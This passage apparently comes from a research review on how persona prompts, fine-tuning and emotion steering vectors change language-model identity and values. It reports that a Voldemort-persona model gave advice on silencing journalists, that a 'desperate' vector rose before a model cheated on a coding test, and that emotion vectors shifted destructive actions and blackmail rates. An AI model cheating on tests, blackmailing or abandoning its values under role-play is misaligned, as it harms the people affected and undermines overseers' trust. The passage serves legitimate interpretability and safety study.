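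One result supports the idea that a description matters most when it names what the model has to choose. Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example to say that the person was fascinated by TED talks on AI. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task that matched the new sentence had the largest change in predicted score among 50 tasks.

### Deep adoption with little change in values

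Personascope, a set of tests that Berczi, Kim and colleagues released in June 2026, measures separately how fully a model adopts an identity and how far its values move. The persona-adoption depth score is based on questions such as "Who are you?" and attempts to make the model drop the role. The value drift score is based mainly on harmful requests and moral questions. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

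The tests covered GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B as Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie. Most combinations of model, persona and method produced a fairly deep identity with little value drift. Voldemort was the main exception, and even there the method mattered. These are the scores for GPT-4.1:

| How the model became Voldemort | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
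| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, active only with a special tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| The same, plus instructions to use his voice and stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with biographical examples refused, while the version with the full system prompt gave advice in Voldemort's voice. The name alone produced most of the identity but less than a third of the value drift. An instruction to answer every question in character evidently causes much of the drift, just as the word "uncooperative" may have caused much of the effect in the disagreeable teams.

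Depth also varied by model. With the full prompt, Llama reached 0.96 and Claude Haiku only 0.35. Claude seldom refused the identity questions and more often answered them as an assistant.

"Value drift" is a narrower measure than its name suggests. Five of its six parts concern refusals and harmful or misaligned answers, so a persona that made a model stingy or afraid of risk could still score near zero, and Marie Curie's low score was almost guaranteed. Most scores come from only eight samples per question, and the wording of the questions affected the results. When Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with open ones, the rate at which Voldemort justified knowing things the character couldn't know, such as how to program in Python, fell from 94% to 55%.

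### From steering back to prompts

Steering experiments show that adding a vector directly can change a model's behaviour. To explain a prompt's effect this way, researchers would also have to show that the prompt activates the vector strongly enough to produce the effect, and that the effect disappears when they remove the vector. Sun and colleagues have partly shown the first, since they found their features by changing emotion labels in prompts. To test the second, researchers could tell a model that it is desperate, subtract the "desperate" vector while the model works, and check whether cheating returns to its usual rate.

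A prompt also adds things that a vector doesn't, such as an instruction to pretend, which may be one reason prompts and steering had different effects on gambles. A prompt may activate an emotion vector even without emotional words. In the coding test, repeated failure was enough to activate the "desperate" vector, so an impossible deadline might affect a model more than the sentence "You are desperate".

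*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) goes further and suggests that the vectors may mainly track situations, such as having few options left, that people happen to describe in emotional terms. It cites Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them, yet activity in the vector for desperation, a negative emotion, rose before the model cheated. A vector for "perfectionist", a trait rather than an emotion, had the same restraining effect as the one for "paranoia".

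This doesn't rule out an emotional explanation, because equally unpleasant emotions can have opposite effects, as fear and anger do on people's risk-taking. But the two accounts lead to different predictions about prompts. If the vector represents a lack of options, telling a model to feel desperate should do little when it has an easy, honest way to finish the task.

Goldenberg and Gross object to the word "emotion" for another reason. In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, while the vectors seem only to influence what the model writes. Their objection is about what to call the vectors and doesn't dispute that blackmail rates changed.

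A direction that represents a concept early in a long conversation may not represent it later. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. After a role-played conversation about the model's own consciousness, the direction still worked for general science questions but had reversed for questions about the model's consciousness. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. An emotion vector built from one-paragraph stories may represent something else at turn 50, so a weak reading there would not prove that the emotion had faded. Researchers would have to rebuild or retest the vector on text from that stage of the conversation.
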